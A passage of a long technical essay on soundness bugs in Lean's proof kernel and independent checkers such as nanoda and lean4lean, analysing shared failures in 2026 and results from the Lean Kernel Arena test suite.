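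VulnCheck's advisory gives a slightly different diagnosis, in which the official kernel failed to check both the argument of the nested type and the structure named in a projection. If the kernel had ignored the structure's name everywhere, it would have shared nanoda's bug. But Lean 4.32.2 fixed the problem by sending the skipped argument through the type checker, and VulnCheck lists that version as safe. The fix would not have worked if the type checker could not detect the bad projection.

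VulnCheck's account is still partly supported. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release notes from 10 August, the official kernel had not been checking the structure's name when it compared two projections. The notes describe the added check as hardening and do not say that anyone could have proved False without it. Still, both programs had ignored the structure's name, though at different points in the code.

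### Three acceptances from two mistakes

Carneiro's checker lean4lean also had the official kernel's bug. According to the postmortem, this was because lean4lean's handling of inductive types is a port of the official code. Carneiro translated the procedure faithfully, so his version lacked the same check.

This was a common-mode failure because lean4lean shared the official kernel's mistake and so could not catch it. A user who ran the official kernel, lean4lean and the older nanoda on Kumar's proof would presumably have received three acceptances, caused by only two separate mistakes. Carneiro's work to prove lean4lean correct exposed the overflow in Lean's expression data, and it might eventually have exposed this problem too. But Thomas describes nested inductive types as one of the last parts of lean4lean that still need formalizing.

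The official kernel and nanoda are a harder pair to classify. Both wrongly accepted Kumar's proof, but the evidence points to separate bugs rather than one shared cause. nanoda had the check that the official kernel lacked, and it would have rejected a different type error in the same position. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a November preprint hostile to automated theorem proving, attributes nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots", but the details of the case do not support this.

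The two programs did share a task, since both had to implement nested inductive types and built-in projections, which are part of Lean's logic. Lean 4 added both features to the Lean 3 kernel. Two bugs in recently added features fit Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some inputs are hard for every programmer, but are far too few to confirm it.

The Lean Kernel Arena turned the case into *Test "nested-unused-param"*. The current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all reject the proof, but an old version of the official kernel, 4.28.0, still accepts it. These results cannot show how many checkers would have rejected the proof in July, because developers have since had the chance to correct their checkers.

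### The claim that every kernel would need the same bug

In March 2026 de Moura argued that an attacker would have to exploit the same bug in every kernel at once. The argument assumes that a mistake in one kernel is unlikely to appear in the others, because they are separate programs written by different people. This assumption held in July, as nanoda did not contain the official kernel's bug and, as far as anyone has shown, the official kernel did not contain nanoda's.

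The conclusion was still wrong. An attacker needs one invalid proof that every kernel accepts, and each kernel may accept it for a different reason. A shared bug is the easiest way to get one, but Kumar's repository showed that it is not the only way. Kernels written by different people are less likely to share bugs, but we can infer little from that about how often their different bugs can be combined.

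De Moura replies in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel "still works", because the attack needed two different bugs in two implementations. He adds that people who rely on a second checker must keep both programs up to date. This claim is weaker but better than the one from March, since finding two bugs that work together is harder than finding one. A third checker that examined the skipped argument and compared the structure's name would have rejected the proof.

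The advice to keep both programs up to date was also correct for this proof. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's projection bug, and a fix was available around 21 July, about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar published the proof on 25 July. Anyone who ran the newest nanoda on his repository that day should have seen it reject the proof, and the disagreement with the official kernel would have revealed the kernel's bug three days before Gopinathan did.

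But the timing was fortunate. Before Chen's bug was fixed, even the current versions of both programs would have accepted the same proof. Updating helps only if somebody has already found one of the bugs. In August, Lean's developers reported another invalid proof that both checkers had accepted.

The older form of the argument is still in use. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis of about 17 million lines. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explained that Lean's kernel exists in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. That was also true of Kumar's disproof, yet two checkers accepted it. De Moura still points to the variety of checkers too. In an October interview, Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na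 matemática*, he answered doubts about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof by saying that community members had checked it with verifiers they had built themselves. That is good evidence if they wrote those verifiers from scratch rather than porting them.

### Whether the timing was a coincidence

Kumar's proof exploited nanoda's bug within days of the fix. He believes the timing was coincidental, but he had worked with an AI model and cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

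Breitner proposed another explanation, that AI models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like these. Several people with access to the new models would then discover old bugs at about the same time, without copying each other. Some evidence from the same week supports him. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), release notes dated 22 July, describes a different soundness bug in the official kernel, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI.

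Breitner's explanation accounts for the wave of discoveries better than for how these two bugs fit together. According to the postmortem, the proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that the official kernel skipped. Whoever or whatever assembled it must have known about nanoda's weakness or found the right expression by trial and error. A model could have learned of the weakness from Chen's report or discovered it independently, and either is consistent with Breitner's view that the model was strong enough to find the official kernel's bug.

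If the model read the report, nanoda's developers faced a familiar problem in computer security, where attackers can learn from a public fix how to exploit everyone who has not yet installed it. Installing fixes promptly is a good defence against that. It would not have been enough if the model found both bugs and combined them by itself, because the next pair could be unknown to everybody else. Nobody has published evidence that shows which happened, such as a record of what the model had read.

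### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed the case at the end of July in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He argued that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, the part that everybody has to trust. He wrote that he did not mean to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and a monstrous new one could turn up tomorrow.

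The kernels of Isabelle/HOL and its relative HOL Light implement only a small set of basic logical rules, and HOL Light's is about 500 lines of code. When a user declares a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs it from those rules, and the kernel checks each step. If that program omits a case, the construction may fail, but no false theorem results. Lean's kernel instead takes the declaration directly and generates the recursor itself, so an omitted case can make False provable.

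Paulson's objection also applies to the use of several checkers. Anyone who writes an external checker has to reimplement whatever is in the official kernel. A larger kernel means more special cases for each of them to miss, and more bugs for an attacker to try to combine. If Lean had constructed nested types and projections outside the kernel, Bailey would not have needed to implement either, and neither of the July bugs could have produced a false theorem in this way. Lean 4.33.0 fixed another soundness bug in the same part of the kernel, in which a user's names could clash with the names that the kernel gives to its auxiliary types, although this did not affect users of comparator.

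Lean has inductive types in its kernel because its users want definitions that a computer can run, and because the kernel can then evaluate recursive functions directly when it compares two expressions. HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation, so a long calculation becomes a long series of small logical steps. Moving inductive types out of Lean's kernel without losing speed would take substantial work, and a small kernel would not protect against faulty axioms or misleading theorem statements.

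Some work at the Lean FRO nevertheless goes in Paulson's direction. Breitner has written lean-inductive-models, which translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms so that a checker for a simpler logic could validate them. A user could then keep Lean's convenient declarations and also check proofs with a second program that does not need the complicated rules. The two checkers would differ in method, which is better than differing only in author, according to Littlewood and Miller's theory.

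The rules for nested types are still unsettled in places. While reviewing the fix for Kumar's bug, a Lean user raised a related case that the fix did not cover, in which the argument has the right type but is not the parameter that belongs there. Nobody has derived False from it. In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, most checkers accept the declaration, including nanoda, lean4lean and the current release of the official kernel, but the official kernel's nightly build rejects it. The Arena counts neither verdict as an error because Lean's developers have not decided which is correct.

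## The invalid proof that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted in August 2026

Lean's developers settled that case for their own kernel on 21 August, when version 4.33.1 began to reject such declarations. The same release fixed a more serious problem in the official kernel, which had accepted a proof of False that nanoda also accepted. In July the two programs had been wrong for different reasons, but this time both seem to have contained the same mistake, which makes this the clearest recorded case of an error shared by two separately maintained Lean checkers.

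The release notes from Lean (2026) list the repair as #14807, its number in Lean's public record of changes. They also list three other faults that could make the official kernel accept something false: a cache that gave inconsistent answers (#14806), a counter that could overflow (#14838) and an outdated arithmetic library (#14833). nanoda caught or was unaffected by the first two, and the third affects only checkers that use the library.

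### A yes-or-no test with a third outcome

The shared bug was in `is_prop`, a short function that checks whether an expression is a proposition. The kernel must check this before it allows a projection to take a field out of a structure. Without this check, proof irrelevance could make 4 equal 6, as in the earlier example of the even numbers.

Code that Lean users discussed in November 2025, in the Zulip Chat Archive, shows how the safeguard works. If the structure is a proposition, the field must be a proposition too, or the kernel reports an error. Wrongly deciding that the field is not a proposition is harmless, because the kernel only rejects a projection that it could have allowed. But if the kernel wrongly decides that the structure is not a proposition, it skips the rule and can allow a projection that it should have rejected.

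`is_prop` worked out the expression's type and simplified that type as far as the rules allowed. The result is usually a universe. If it is `Prop`, the answer is yes, and if it is `Type 0` or higher, the answer is no. But the computation can also stop early at what is called a stuck expression, which is not visibly a universe because some part of it cannot be evaluated.

The old function only checked whether the result was `Prop`. A stuck expression is not `Prop`, so the function returned false, although the kernel had not established anything and should have rejected the term. The corrected function stops with an error unless the result is a universe.

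The invalid proof used one type in two places. In the first, the kernel could finish the computation and found that the type was a proposition, so proof irrelevance applied. In the second, the computation got stuck, `is_prop` returned `false`, and a projection extracted a field that should have been inaccessible. Two different values then counted as equal, which implies False.

The official kernel also contained the mistake twice. The code for inductive types had its own copy of the old test, next to a comment that it should use `is_prop`. The first fix missed this copy, so the developers corrected it in a second fix, #14843. Both fixes are in version 4.33.1.

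The developers report that nanoda accepted the "bogus proof" and that they believe lean4lean does not have this bug. They do not show nanoda's code alongside their own, so the conclusion that nanoda made the same mistake is partly an inference from their description. It is a natural inference, and later test results support it.

### One bug and several invalid proofs

The Lean Kernel Arena keeps examples of these proofs. One, in *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"*, relies on the faulty proposition test and a projection. In results from late August, after the fix, the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all rejected it. The official kernel from an earlier release, 4.28.0, accepted it, as did an entry called still-nanoda. That entry may be an older copy of nanoda, judging by its name and its similar running time and memory use.

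If the guess is right, the old nanoda had the same bug as the old official kernel but did not accept every proof that the bug let through there. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* contains a second proof, submitted by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI. It relies on the same weakness but recovers the hidden data through a recursor instead of a projection, so the safeguard on projections doesn't apply. The old official kernel accepted this proof, but the old nanoda rejected it.

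The proof in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* relies on both the official kernel's faulty cache and the faulty proposition test. The proof in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* relies only on the cache. The checker still-nanoda rejected both proofs.

An earlier bug had disabled the same safeguard in a different way. A universe level can be written as a formula that simplifies to the level of `Prop`. The official kernel compared the formula as written, so it again treated a proposition as if it were not one. Lean's developers fixed this in version 4.33.0, on 10 August. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"*, still-nanoda rejects a proof that exploits the bug.

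| What the invalid proof relies on | Official kernel 4.28.0 | still-nanoda | lean4lean, after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition test, through a projection | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Proposition test, through a recursor | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Proposition test and cache together | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Cache alone | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Universe level not simplified | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

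In the Knight and Leveson experiment, too, a shared oversight caused far more failures in one program than in another. In the Lean and nanoda case, the code surrounding the mistake would have protected a user of both checkers against four of the five proofs. That would be a good record against random mistakes, but it is much less reassuring against someone who can try several routes and keep the one that works.

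In the 10 August release notes, Lean's developers warned that some of the bugs fixed in that version also affect comparator, "unless external checkers like nanoda are used as well" (Lean, 2026). This advice was reasonable for the bugs then known, provided that the user had an up-to-date nanoda. Eleven days later, the developers published a fix for a bug to which this advice did not apply.

### Faults that nanoda escaped

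#### The order-dependent cache

Comparing two expressions can take a lot of computation, so the official kernel recorded successful comparisons by grouping the expressions. If it found A equal to B and then B equal to C, it put all three in one group. Afterwards it could treat A and C as equal without comparing them.

This would be safe if the kernel's comparison were transitive, but it isn't, because the procedure sometimes fails to recognise expressions that are definitionally equal. The kernel might find A equal to B and B equal to C, but fail to find A equal to C when comparing them directly. With the groups, the result for A and C depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made.

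The extra yes was correct, since equality in the logic does carry over from A to C, and the developers describe the comparison as sound but incomplete. But the kernel could get a yes at one point and a no at another while building the same recursor. In the Arena's example, the recursor's type expected an induction hypothesis that its computation rule did not supply, and this mismatch was enough to derive False.

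Fix #14806 replaced the groups with a plain record of each pair compared. Selsam had reported the issue, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits. nanoda and lean-inductive-models, Breitner's program that translates inductive types into simpler forms, each caught both.

A second checker had to construct the recursor itself to catch this fault. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, kernels that do so reject the example. In the late-August results, two other checkers, rpylean and nyaya, still accepted it. rpylean is written in Python, so using a different programming language did not prevent the error. The example depended on internal values particular to the official kernel, so rpylean and nyaya are unlikely to have reproduced the same cache failure. They more plausibly relied on the recursor that came with the exported proof, but this is an inference.

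With #14808, the official kernel also checks each recursor after generating it, whereas previously it installed the recursor unchecked. It confirms that each computation rule produces the type the recursor specifies. Checking only that the rule has a type would miss the error above, because a function that still needs one more argument also has a valid type. The new check gives a user of one checker some of the benefit of a second, though it runs in the same program as the rest of the kernel and depends on the same comparison code.

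#### The reference-count overflow

Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, so enough references could overflow it. The runtime might then free an object that the kernel was still using, and the kernel would then read whatever had replaced it.

An attacker needed a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory to trigger the overflow. Fix #14838 freezes an object's reference count when it overflows. The object then stays in memory, which is wasteful but safe. Lean's September release notes (2026) trace the method to Koka, another programming language.

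To catch this fault, a second checker had to avoid Lean's runtime, as nanoda does because it is written in Rust. Rerunning the official kernel in a fresh process would not have helped, and neither would a new checking algorithm written in Lean. lean-inductive-models caught both exploits of the cache by using a different method, but the Lean Kernel Arena lists it as a Lean program, so it was presumably exposed to this fault, as was lean4lean.

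#### The arithmetic library

The fourth fault was outside Lean, in old versions of the GMP library. Lean's portable Linux releases contained GMP 6.1.2, which came from an old package collection that the developers used for compatibility. With #14833, Lean requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer.

The developers note that independent kernels "that do not depend on GMP" will catch such errors. A checker written from scratch in another language, by someone who had never read Lean's code, could still get the same wrong product if that language uses an old GMP for multiplication. A user can also build the official kernel without GMP, since Lean has its own code for large numbers. That build uses the same logical rules as a build with GMP but different arithmetic code.

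A related change, #14849, limits each number the kernel computes to 128 MB by default. The limit saves time and memory, and it keeps numbers to sizes that the kernel's arithmetic library has handled often. A library is most likely to have unnoticed bugs in how it handles rare inputs, and an attacker would look for them there.

nanoda's separate arithmetic has been valuable before. In 2022 nanoda caught an arithmetic bug. That success and the August failure are compatible, because they concern different layers. A checker can have entirely independent arithmetic and still ask the wrong question about a stuck type.

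### Where nanoda and lean4lean came from

Lean4lean is a port of Lean's C++ kernel, so it gets the same algorithmic speed improvements, but the Lean Kernel Arena warns that it probably shares some of the kernel's implementation bugs too. The August bug did not turn up in lean4lean, which suggests that shared bugs don't come mainly from shared code.

nanoda's family tree is different. The old README of nanoda describes the project as "based on Gabriel Ebner's trepplein". trepplein was an external checker for Lean 3, written in Scala. The first nanoda repository dates from August 2019 and received its last changes in March 2021. A list of formal-reasoning software in the directory Ecosyste.ms notes that it "became nanoda-lib", which is the nanoda in use today.

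Nanoda's documented ancestor is trepplein, another external checker, rather than the C++ kernel. These documents don't establish how much of trepplein's design survives in the current program, or whether trepplein's author worked from the C++ code.

Nanoda also differs from a port in its purpose. In *Any projects rewriting Lean4 C++ parts in Rust*, a thread on Lean's Zulip forum, Xue (2026) asked about efforts to replace Lean's C++ code. Henrik Böving answered that people wanted nanoda as a second implementation of the type theory, so that they could test against more than one, and that it was not meant to rewrite anything.

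Still, an author can adopt an idea without copying any code. In the old README, nanoda's author thanks de Moura, Ullrich, Ebner, Carneiro and others who created or documented Lean or shared what they knew on Zulip. A conscientious implementer should learn from such people, but it means that nanoda's author learned the rules partly from the people who wrote the official kernel and lean4lean. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had much less contact with each other, and their programs still failed on the same inputs.

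trepplein itself is an unlikely source of the faulty safeguard. Built-in projections arrived with Lean 4, so somebody had to write nanoda's rule for them after the project had moved on from Lean 3. The author might have consulted the C++ kernel, read a description of the rule, or worked it out alone. Nobody has published a history of that part of nanoda that would settle the question.

The shared error could have arisen without copying. Checkers needed a test for propositions before Lean 4, because proof irrelevance applies only to proofs of propositions. In that use, a wrong "no" only means that the checker fails to recognise two proofs as equal and may reject something valid. The safeguard on projections also depends on whether something is a proposition, but there a wrong "no" is dangerous. An author who reused a familiar test could easily overlook this difference, and two authors could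 do so independently. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which some inputs are hard for everybody, but it is a conjecture about how two people worked.

### Whether ancestry predicts shared bugs

The official kernel shared its July bug with lean4lean but not nanoda, and apparently shared its August bug with nanoda but not lean4lean. Comparing these cases with the other known faults gives a rough test of how well common ancestry predicts shared bugs.

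| Fault in the official kernel | Did lean4lean share it? | Did nanoda share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in the summary stored with each expression | Yes | Unknown |
| Unchecked argument in nested types (July) | Yes | No |
| Universe level not simplified | Unknown before the fix | Probably not |
| Order-dependent cache | Unknown before the fix | No |
| Proposition test | Developers believe not | Yes |
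| Reference-count overflow | Presumably | No |
| Old GMP library | Presumably | Presumably not |

In the table, lean4lean shares four of the five faults for which it has an answer, and nanoda shares only one of six. This difference is weaker evidence that ancestry predicts shared faults than it looks, because two of lean4lean's four were inferred from the fact that it is a Lean program. Those two are in the table because of ancestry, so they can't count as evidence that ancestry predicts shared faults.

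Excluding those two, lean4lean shared two faults and apparently lacked a third, which is too few cases to estimate a rate. The table also lists only known faults in the official kernel, and developers usually report on other checkers only after examining them. A bug that all three programs still contain would not appear in the table.

When one program imports code from another, as lean4lean did with the expression data that overflowed, one fix can repair both. If the code is translated instead, as with the nested types, each program has its own copy, and later changes can make the copies differ. A bug may then be fixed in only one copy, or introduced in only one.

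Drift is one way lean4lean could have avoided accepting the invalid proof in August. Carneiro might also have written the proposition test differently from the start, or another check might have rejected the proof before it reached that test. Carneiro hopes that the verification work on lean4lean will help justify future changes to the kernel, and such work could force an author to handle the stuck case. But the developers don't say why they believe lean4lean was safe, and the Arena's late-August results are for a version that Carneiro could already have corrected.

 

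When one program's author has copied or imported code from another program, it is reasonable to suspect that the two share a fault. The absence of copying is weaker evidence that they don't. It helped nanoda in the nested types, the cache and the runtime, but not in the one test where its author had apparently reasoned the same way as the official kernel's developers.

The August case therefore shows that it is risky to choose a second checker based only on how distantly it is related to the official kernel. A user who excluded lean4lean as too closely related and used nanoda instead would have seen both the kernel and nanoda accept the invalid proof. Adding lean4lean would probably have exposed the bug.

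### Whether some kernel still catches every bug

In March 2026 de Moura stated that some independent kernel had caught every bug. The 2022 arithmetic bug fits that claim. The events of summer 2026 may fit it too, depending on what "caught" means.

The statement could mean that comparing kernels revealed each bug, but that would be false. Comparison did not reveal the overflow in Lean's expression data or the July bug, and Selsam, using OpenAI's internal models, reported the bugs in the cache, the proposition test and the reference count. nanoda's rejections of the cache exploits confirmed a fault in the official kernel, but only after Selsam had reported it.

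A more generous reading is that for every bug, at least one other kernel would have rejected the invalid proof if someone had run that kernel. This holds for the cache and reference-count bugs, because nanoda would have rejected those proofs. It holds for the July bug only from about 21 July, when nanoda's own fix became available.

Nanoda accepted the proof, so for the proposition test, the generous reading depends on lean4lean. If the developers are right about lean4lean, it would have caught the bug. But lean4lean is a port, so de Moura's statement about independent kernels would still need another example.

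At least one other checker might have caught the bug unaided. The June slides from Lean (2026) list nanobruijn, another checker written in Rust, and by late August it and several others rejected the proof. Those results came after the fix, when the checkers' developers had had time to respond. Running versions from before 21 August on the same proof would show whether any of them already rejected it.

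The slides also make a more cautious claim, that disagreement between independent kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". This remains true, but the official kernel and nanoda did not disagree on this proof.

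## Thirty-six Lean checkers on one test suite

Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean are too few programs, with too few known bugs, to show how often separately written checkers fail together. The Lean Kernel Arena offers a larger sample and publishes every checker's verdict on every test, so it can be read as a small version of the Knight and Leveson experiment. But nobody designed it as one, and the raw counts overstate the number of independent checkers.

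Breitner announced the Arena in January 2026. By 25 February, according to his update in the Lean Kernel Arena discussion thread, it had five checkers: the official kernel, lean4lean, nanoda, an unfinished version of rpylean, and his own deliberately simple "mini" kernel. He offered a drink to anyone who found a hole in the mini kernel. By 28 November there were 36 entries in fourteen programming languages, including COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86-64 assembly. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes one that runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine.

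### What counts as a wrong answer

In November the suite had 277 tests: 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid proofs that it should accept, and 30 corner cases with no expected answer. About half the tests belonged to a tutorial that introduces Lean's logic one feature at a time for people writing a new checker. Another 46 measured speed. The largest test was all of Mathlib, a file of 5.9 GB and 112 million lines according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

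A checker can also decline a test, for instance because it does not support some feature of Lean. Crashes and timeouts also count as declining. The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and declined tests count as neither. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"* describes a dummy checker that declined every test, which an earlier version of the site included as a technical aid. It never gave a wrong answer, so it would rank above lean4lean under the current system.

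Lean has no complete written specification, so someone also has to decide which proofs count as invalid. On the Arena's first day, nanoda's only wrong acceptance was a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Breitner conceded in the Lean Kernel Arena thread that nobody could prove False this way. He kept the test because the official kernel makes the check, and because he had "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". A wrong acceptance in the Arena is therefore not always a soundness bug, and the official kernel has a perfect score partly because the tests treat its behavior as correct.

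On 25 of the 30 corner cases, at least one checker accepts and at least one rejects. Most of these disagreements do not reveal a bug, so treating every disagreement as a sign of one would produce many false alarms.

### Twenty-nine wrong acceptances

Twenty-seven of the 36 entries accept none of the invalid proofs. Of the other nine, tenet-jvm accepts one invalid proof; nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel and canonical-min accept two each; lazylean accepts three; rpylean and metalean-slow accept four each; metalean-fast accepts five; and nanoclo-fortran accepts six. The total is 29 wrong acceptances, or about 0.3 per invalid proof.

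If the checkers failed independently, those 29 would be spread thinly. Suppose a checker that accepts n of the 97 invalid proofs has a chance of n/97 of accepting any particular one. The chance that none of the nine accepts a given proof is then the product of the nine terms (1 − n/97), which is 0.737. The chance that exactly one accepts it is 0.230, which leaves 0.033 for two or more. Multiplying by 97 gives the expected number of tests in each row:

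| Checkers that accept the same invalid proof | Tests expected under independence | Tests observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 83 |
| One | 22.3 | 7 |
| Two | 3.0 | 2 |
| Three or more | 0.2 | 5 |

Six checkers wrongly accept the same test, rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested. If the checkers' errors were independent, the chance that six or more would wrongly accept the same one of the 97 tests would be about six in a million.

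Judging by its name, the test concerns the computation rule of a recursor for a nested type, combined with proof irrelevance. Nested types were also the source of the official kernel's July bug. Nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran and lazylean also accept a companion test without the nesting. The other three, vow-lean-kernel and the two metalean entries, accept only the nested version. Perhaps their developers wrote a check for ordinary types and forgot the nested ones, but the verdicts alone can't establish that.

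The six programs are written in five languages: Rust, Fortran, Vow, C++ and Lean. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures on the hard inputs, as with the AI-written programs of Ron and colleagues.

Even so, a second checker usually helped. The 36 entries form 630 pairs, and only 18 of those pairs have an invalid proof that both entries accept. Averaged over all pairs, two entries both accept an invalid proof about 17 times less often than a single entry does. If their failures were independent, this would happen about 120 times less often. The students' programs in 1986 showed the same pattern.

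### Thirty-six entries, at most 23 lineages

Many of the entries are related. Some are two builds of the same program, and others are forks, which are modified copies of existing programs. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, nanobruijn is a fork of nanoda that represents variables differently. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an earlier fork that skips some comparisons between the types of proofs. Sonanoda is no longer listed, but an entry called sokonanoda is.

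| Family | Entries | Evidence that they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | official, official-nightly, lean4lean | Two versions of one program, and a port |
| nanoda | nanoda, nanobruijn, sokonanoda | One documented fork, and one apparent from its name |
| con- | con-leche, con-ron, con-ron-stream, con-agua | Names, and nine tests that all four decline |
| tenet | tenet, tenet-hs, tenet-jvm | Names |
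| kefir | kefir, kefir-wasm | Same version number |
| pestka | pestka, pestka-wasm | Same version number |
| metalean | metalean-slow, metalean-fast | Same version number |
| nanoclo | nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran | Names |

These eight families account for 21 entries. The remaining fifteen have no obvious relatives, which gives 23 lineages. The true number may be lower, because an author can borrow code without saying so or choosing a similar name. For example, nano-lean and gruszka give the same verdict on all 30 corner cases, including thirteen where both differ from the official kernel. They may share code, or their authors may have made the same decisions about how complete a checker should be. Forks are apparently common enough that the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes its program as written from scratch and adds "Not a nanoda fork."

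Lean's slides from June say that the Arena "hosts independent kernel implementations" and name four: the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn. These form two lineages, since lean4lean is a port of the official kernel and nanobruijn is a fork of nanoda. The four are separate programs, but running all of them gives fewer independent checks than it seems. It is also doubtful that nanobruijn would have caught the August bug on its own, because a fork keeps any mistakes in the code its author leaves unchanged.

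#### The estimate with relatives merged

Counting related programs separately exaggerates the evidence against independence, because they are likely to fail together. The six checkers that accept rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested come from four families. If a family counts as accepting a proof whenever any of its members does, seven families have 23 wrong acceptances between them. If the families failed independently, more than one family would wrongly accept the same test in about two cases, but this happened in seven. The chance that four or more families would wrongly accept any one test, as they did with rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested, would be about 0.3 percent.

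The tests also differ greatly in difficulty. Of the 97 invalid proofs, 47 are tutorial exercises, which account for only one wrong acceptance. Of the 29 wrong acceptances, 26 fall on 37 short tests in the group that contains the proofs from July and August. If families failed independently within that group, we would expect more than one family to wrongly accept about 3.5 tests, but the observed number is six. Under the same assumption, the chance of four or more families wrongly accepting a test rises to about 2.6 percent.

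Merging related checkers and leaving out the easy tests removes most of the apparent dependence. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, but it doesn't help users, who cannot choose to encounter only invalid proofs of average difficulty. The evidence for dependence that remains after both corrections is suggestive but weak.

The age of the tests could explain some of what remains. Authors can fix a checker only after a test appears, so more checkers will wrongly accept a recent test than an old one, even if both are equally hard. Six checkers may accept the same test just because their authors have not yet dealt with it.

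### A checker written by an AI agent

An AI system wrote at least one of the nine checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the work as "100% agentic, carried out with Claude Code", Anthropic's programming agent. The checker is written in Vow, a new language that Paulo Matos developed for AI agents. He challenged the agent to write a complete Lean kernel in it.

The same description calls the checker "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the results below that sentence list two invalid proofs that it accepts. One is rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested. The other is inductive-undeclared-universe, which nanoclo-fortran also accepts. Other programs also made each of these errors, which is evidence against the hope that an AI-written checker will at least have unusual bugs, though very weak evidence because there are only two errors.

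vow-lean-kernel is more careful about features it does not support. It declines 11 invalid and 33 valid tests, and it wrongly rejects only one valid proof. Other authors may also have used AI without mentioning it, so a comparison between AI-written and human-written entries is not possible from the Arena's results.

### How much a clean score is worth

In November, eleven entries answered all 247 scored tests correctly. This shows that they handle the known cases, but their developers had access to the tests. Unlike Knight and Leveson, the Arena uses the same tests for every entry and invites developers to download them.

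On the day the Arena opened, James Hanson pointed out the one invalid proof that nanoda accepted, and Chris Bailey added the missing check within half an hour. All 36 entries now reject that proof. In late August rpylean still accepted the test built around the official kernel's faulty cache, but by November it rejected it. These fixes improved the checkers, but they also mean that the published scores underestimate how often the checkers failed as first written.

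The tests cannot reveal a fault that nobody has found. Breitner reported in a February update that the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda had each passed every test, though not all at the same time, because they supported different versions of Lean. The official kernel already contained the unchecked argument in nested types that Kumar's proof exploited in July. The older copy of the Lean Kernel Arena that included sonanoda had only 49 invalid tests, and sonanoda rejected all of them. The number of invalid tests has since nearly doubled, partly because of the summer's bugs. A perfect score on those 49 would have revealed nothing about the August error that the official kernel and nanoda shared.

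A correct rejection also may not show that a checker contains the right rule. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, its setup for nanoda reports every kind of failure as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct rejection. This hardly matters to a user, since the proof does not get through either way.

According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds*, results can properly be compared only within one round, because the checkers, the tests and the version of Lean change between rounds. The November results come from a round that was still in progress.

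### What it costs to require agreement

Requiring every checker to accept a proof leads to more wrong rejections. With all 36 entries, the rule would be useless. The entry canonical-min, a small kernel written in Lean, accepts only 42 of the 150 valid proofs, rejects 64 and declines 44. Eleven entries fail to accept Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. Most of them decline it or run out of time, but two reject it, which would mean the library was broken if those results were correct.

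A sensible user would leave those programs out but would have more reason to include lean4lean. It accepts Mathlib and none of the 97 invalid proofs, and it would probably have exposed the August bug. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, it also wrongly rejects seven valid proofs. Five are speed tests, and the other two are larger files called reachability and navier-stokes-euler, the second a 1.5 GB export.

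The official kernel takes about 11 minutes to accept navier-stokes-euler, while lean4lean rejects it after 76 seconds. The Arena does not give the reason. It may be lean4lean's limit on nested calls, which would also fit the five speed tests, since these are valid proofs on which a checker can easily do far more work than necessary. If so, the rejections come from a cautious limit, not a disagreement about the logic. But the user sees only a rejection, so somebody who understands both programs has to find out whether lean4lean stopped too early or found a bug in the official kernel. For a proof of that size, this could take much longer than running both checkers.

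Computer time is much less of a constraint than finding people who can interpret a disagreement between checkers. The official kernel checks Mathlib in about 34 minutes, lean4lean takes about 40, and the fastest entry, nano-lean, takes just over one minute. A user could run all 25 checkers that accept Mathlib in well under a day.

Requiring agreement only among the checkers that give a verdict keeps incomplete programs from blocking valid proofs, but it also lets the contents of a proof determine how many checkers judge it. For example, Breitner's mini kernel and metalean-slow both decline the Arena's version of the July proof, which is invalid, and metalean-fast accepts it. A user who ran those three under this rule would accept the proof because the only checker that gave a verdict accepted it.

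## Rocq, Agda and Lean: when checkers follow the same written logic

All 36 entries in the Arena are meant to implement the same logic, so if one of Lean's own rules allowed a proof of False, every checker that implemented the rules correctly would accept it. In each Lean bug described so far, a program departed from the rules its author meant to follow. Rocq and Agda, however, have each had a mistake in the rules themselves.

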